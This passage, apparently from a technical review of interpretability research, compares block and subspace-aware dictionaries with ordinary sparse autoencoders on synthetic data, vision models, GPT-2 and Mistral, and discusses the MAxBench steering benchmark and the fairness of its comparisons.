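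On the data with co-occurring concepts, Tournament Top-K raised the fraction of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram were testing their own method here, although their test of the original block dictionary is independent. They tested Tournament Top-K only on synthetic shapes. In a real model, two concepts may have subspaces that permanently overlap, and the rule could then prevent their blocks from firing together when both concepts are present.

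Blocks can also merge concepts. Every block had three directions, so one block sometimes captured up to three line segments. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore tried a mixture of 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. They hoped each shape would be captured by a block of the right size, but this didn't happen under any selection rule they tried.

Under ordinary TopK, larger blocks tended to have larger norms, so TopK selected them too often. Most line segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and the dictionary failed on the curved shapes. The norm of random noise grows as $\sqrt b$, where $b$ is the number of directions in a block, but dividing each norm by $\sqrt b$ favored one-dimensional blocks too strongly. Subtracting a penalty proportional to $b$ also failed, as did replacing TopK with JumpReLU. Yet the correct assignment of shapes to blocks would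 have had a lower loss than the ordinary dictionary. Jerpelea and Ananthram conclude that training can't reach this assignment because, once a shape has settled in a block during the first few passes, moving it to another would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### What blocks find in vision models

For real activations, Fel and colleagues first had to decide how accurate a reconstruction needs to be. They gradually coarsened the activations of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and checked when simple classifiers trained on those activations began to fail. Performance at recognizing and outlining objects hardly dropped until the coarsened activations explained only about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90%.

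At the 80% level, blocks with more than one direction gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and number of active blocks tested. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and smaller blocks did better in larger dictionaries. Results were similar at the 90% level and for all three versions of the method. This is the best evidence so far that real activations have some of the structure that blocks assume, because each extra coordinate adds to the description length. However, the method's developers ran the test, and the single directions they compared against were their own design with a block size of one.

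Description length rewards the best size for a whole dictionary, but individual blocks may use fewer directions than they have. To estimate how many they use, Fel and colleagues computed the stable rank of each block's coordinates over many inputs:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\max_i s_i^2}$$

The singular values $s_i$ measure how much the coordinates vary along each independent direction. The stable rank is 1 if they vary along only one direction, and 3 if they vary equally along three. The average stable rank leveled off at about 3, even when blocks had 16 directions, and Fel and colleagues take this as the typical dimension of a concept in DINOv3. But a block that holds three unrelated one-dimensional concepts would also have a stable rank of about 3, so the average doesn't show whether blocks hold single multi-dimensional concepts or several merged ones.

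In a test that used one block at a time to detect the object classes in a standard collection of photographs, blocks did better than single directions at every sparsity. The comparison favors blocks because each one supplies a position as well as a strength. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks of three on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images with text, and found dedicated blocks for color, position, orientation and shape in artificial images. But when they removed blocks to test their effect on labeled photographs, they had to remove quite a few at once because most concepts were split among several blocks.

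A clearer example of one block representing a whole concept comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that detect curves, each responding to a limited range of orientations. Gorton later found SAE latents that respond to orientations these neurons miss, but each latent also covers only a small range. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary with blocks of 16 directions and found that a single block was active for every orientation.

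They then varied the orientation $\theta$ of artificial curves and split the block's contribution into waves of increasing frequency:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\geq1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

Here $m_0$ is the average contribution, and the vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ span the plane in which the wave of frequency $\omega$ goes around $\omega$ times. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all orientations. The second has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which could explain why some of the known neurons respond to both.

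This is the same kind of bent loop that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months of the year. Stable rank can undercount the dimensions of such a loop. If each wave traces a round loop, the direction with the most variance holds about 29.5% of the total, so the stable rank is about 3.4. But the first three waves, which hold 89% of the variance, span six dimensions. An average stable rank of three for DINOv3 may therefore understate how many dimensions its concepts span.

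Fel and colleagues call the division of orientations among SAE latents an artifact of the SAE. That is right about the latents, but the network's own neurons are also tuned to different orientations, as motor cells are to different directions of movement. The block is a compact description of this population code. It does not show that the network stored orientation in one place. The block was also found without any intervention to test whether later layers use the loop as a whole.

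### Subspace-aware SAEs on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi ran the most closely matched comparison of blocks and single latents in a language model. They trained their subspace-aware SAE and three ordinary types of SAE on one layer of GPT-2, using the same 300 million tokens. Each dictionary had 24,576 directions and used about 120 at a time. The subspace-aware SAE grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active at a time. To measure absorption, they computed how much of a concept other units supplied when its main units fell short. They did this for the first letters of words and for ten families of words, such as weekdays, countries and colors.

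| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Subspace-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of first letters | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Absorption of word families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first row scores GPT-2's predictions when it runs on the reconstruction, on a scale where its normal predictions are 100% and its predictions with the activation set to zero are 0%. The subspace-aware SAE lost 1.3%, about three to four times as much as the others. Its groups were also harder to label, presumably because a group that covers several related words has no short description. However, it had far less absorption. Within a word family, this is partly because the unit is now a group. If "Monday" and "weekday" have directions in the same group, one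 can substitute for the other without involving a different unit.

The advantage on first letters depends on dictionary size and sparsity. Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of three sizes at three levels of sparsity, and the subspace-aware SAE had the lowest average absorption of first letters in four of the nine combinations. The main comparison shows its largest lead. For word families, its absorption was lowest in all nine combinations, although in one case by only half a percentage point. Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised the absorption of word families from 23.9% to 43.4%, so much of the benefit came from larger groups.

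Some results for ordinary SAEs are surprising. Matryoshka training is meant to reduce absorption, but here it produced the most absorption on first letters. First-letter absorption also rose with L0 on this measure, whereas Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs. Their different model and stricter definition may explain the difference, but a replication by another group would make the comparison more convincing.

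Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether units that detect a word family, such as weekdays or months, can be used to identify which word is present. A classifier given one group of six numbers identified the correct word 86.2% of the time. With up to six latents from BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary SAEs, accuracy was 68.9%.

The numbers are matched, but the rule for choosing latents puts an SAE at a disadvantage, because a latent had to fire on at least half of a family's examples. A latent that fires only on "Monday" fires on about a seventh of weekday examples, so the rule excludes it, although seven such latents, one per day, would identify every day perfectly. The test therefore compares groups with *general* latents. With up to 24 numbers, accuracy rose to 94.8% for the subspace-aware SAE and 86.7% for BatchTopK, which cut the lead from 17 points to 8. The result shows that one group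 can carry both the family and the member, but it does not show that the SAE lacks this information.

### How many units share the months

Counting units can exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of dictionary. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi colored each point on Mistral 7B's circle of months by the unit that contributed most in that direction. Covering the circle took 12 latents from the public SAE but only two subspace-aware groups. The two groups supplied 67% of the activity of the eight groups that responded to month names, while the 12 latents supplied 28% of the activity of the 77 latents that did.

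Each of these groups has eight directions, so two groups have 16 directions, compared with 12 SAE latents, and eight groups have 64, compared with 77. The two dictionaries therefore use similar numbers of directions for the months. Their training was not matched either. The SAE had 65,536 latents, an L0 of 285 and a billion training tokens, while the subspace-aware SAE had half as many directions, 80 active numbers and half as many training tokens.

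The group makes the months easier to find. In the strongest group, the average positions of the 12 months form a complete circle in calendar order. Anyone who finds that group also gets the order of the months, without working out which of 77 latents belong together.

The groups also affect what Mistral writes. Dalili and Mahdavi used prompts that repeat a sentence but stop before the month, and they removed the month group's subspace from the activation at the month's first mention. The total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the group that was second best at detecting months hardly changed that probability. Adding the month group's average direction to prompts with no month in them raised it from 5.6% to as much as 83.0%. These interventions show that the group affects whether Mistral writes a month, but because they average over month names, they don't test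 whether the position *within* the group determines which month. The experiment also had no ordinary SAE for comparison.

To see how the size of a concept matters, they returned to the synthetic data in which TopK SAEs had fragmented 16-dimensional concepts. The subspace-aware SAE had as many directions as the TopK SAEs and could activate four groups, one for each concept in an input. These are the shares of each concept's variance that the dictionaries explained:

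| Dictionary | Active numbers | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 64 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| Groups of 8 | 32 | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

With 64 active numbers, groups of eight did slightly better than TopK on all but one-dimensional concepts. With 32, they did much better on the largest concepts, but TopK did better on those with one, four and 12 dimensions. A 12-dimensional concept needs two groups, and 32 active numbers make only four groups, too few to cover every such concept in the input. The wrong group size therefore hurts performance, and a scalar dictionary may be better for small concepts.

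The penalty on unused dimensions corrects this only partly. In a separate simulation with groups of ten, it reduced the number of dimensions groups used for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2.

### MAxBench and concepts with many values

*MAxBench*, the September 2026 benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, is an independent test of ten methods. It covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years in four models. The methods include single directions, flat subspaces, mixtures of factor analyzers and, for days, fitted curves, but no block dictionary. The SAE method uses up to 16 latents from a public SAE, or four for days, choosing those whose activity best matches the presence of the concept.

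Appapogu and colleagues draw random points $s$ from each method's representation of a concept and mix them into the model's activation $h$ while it answers an unrelated question:

$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,s$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. As in *AxBench*, another language model rates the answer's use of the concept, its fluency and how well it follows the instruction, each from 0 to 2. A fourth rating measures how varied the answers are. If every point from the "days" representation produced "Monday", the variety would be zero. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, so a method has to do reasonably well on all four to score well.

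On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, SAE latents averaged 0.99 over the six concepts. Mixtures of factor analyzers averaged 1.40, and flat subspaces centered on the concept's mean activation averaged between 1.54 and 1.59. The scores for days varied greatly between models:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
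| Difference in means (one direction) | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Subspaces centered on the concept's mean | 1.77–1.81 | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

SAE latents clearly beat the mixture on Llama and roughly matched the single direction on three of the models, but they always did much worse than the centered subspaces. A curve fitted through all seven days of the week scored 1.93 on Gemma 3 27B, the highest score for days on any model. On Llama and Qwen, the curve did no better than prompting.

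The low SAE scores are weaker evidence against scalar dictionaries than they seem, because the benchmark does not use the latents as an SAE would. It multiplies their decoder directions by random numbers centered on zero, about half of them negative, whereas an SAE's activations are never negative. It also gives the SAE no offset, while the flat subspaces start from the concept's average activation. When Appapogu and colleagues removed the offset from the other methods, those methods' scores fell too. Random noise around the concept's average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 on Gemma 3 1B, well above the SAE. This noise did much worse on the other three models, so the directions also matter.

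A fairer version would set the chosen latents to activations they reach on text about the concept, and add the same offset for every method. It would also have to allow more than four latents for days of the week, because an SAE with one latent per day needs seven.

The mixture of factor analyzers is more comparable to the SAE, since both learn from general text and researchers pick out the relevant parts afterwards. Shafran and colleagues, who developed it for language models, report that it steers better than SAE latents in most settings, typically with about twice the score for coherence and relevance to the concept. In this comparison, they steer by moving the activation toward the center of a region, a single point that doesn't depend on the region's ten directions. As in *MAxBench*, some of the advantage may therefore come from knowing where a concept's activations lie rather than from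 describing how they vary in several dimensions.
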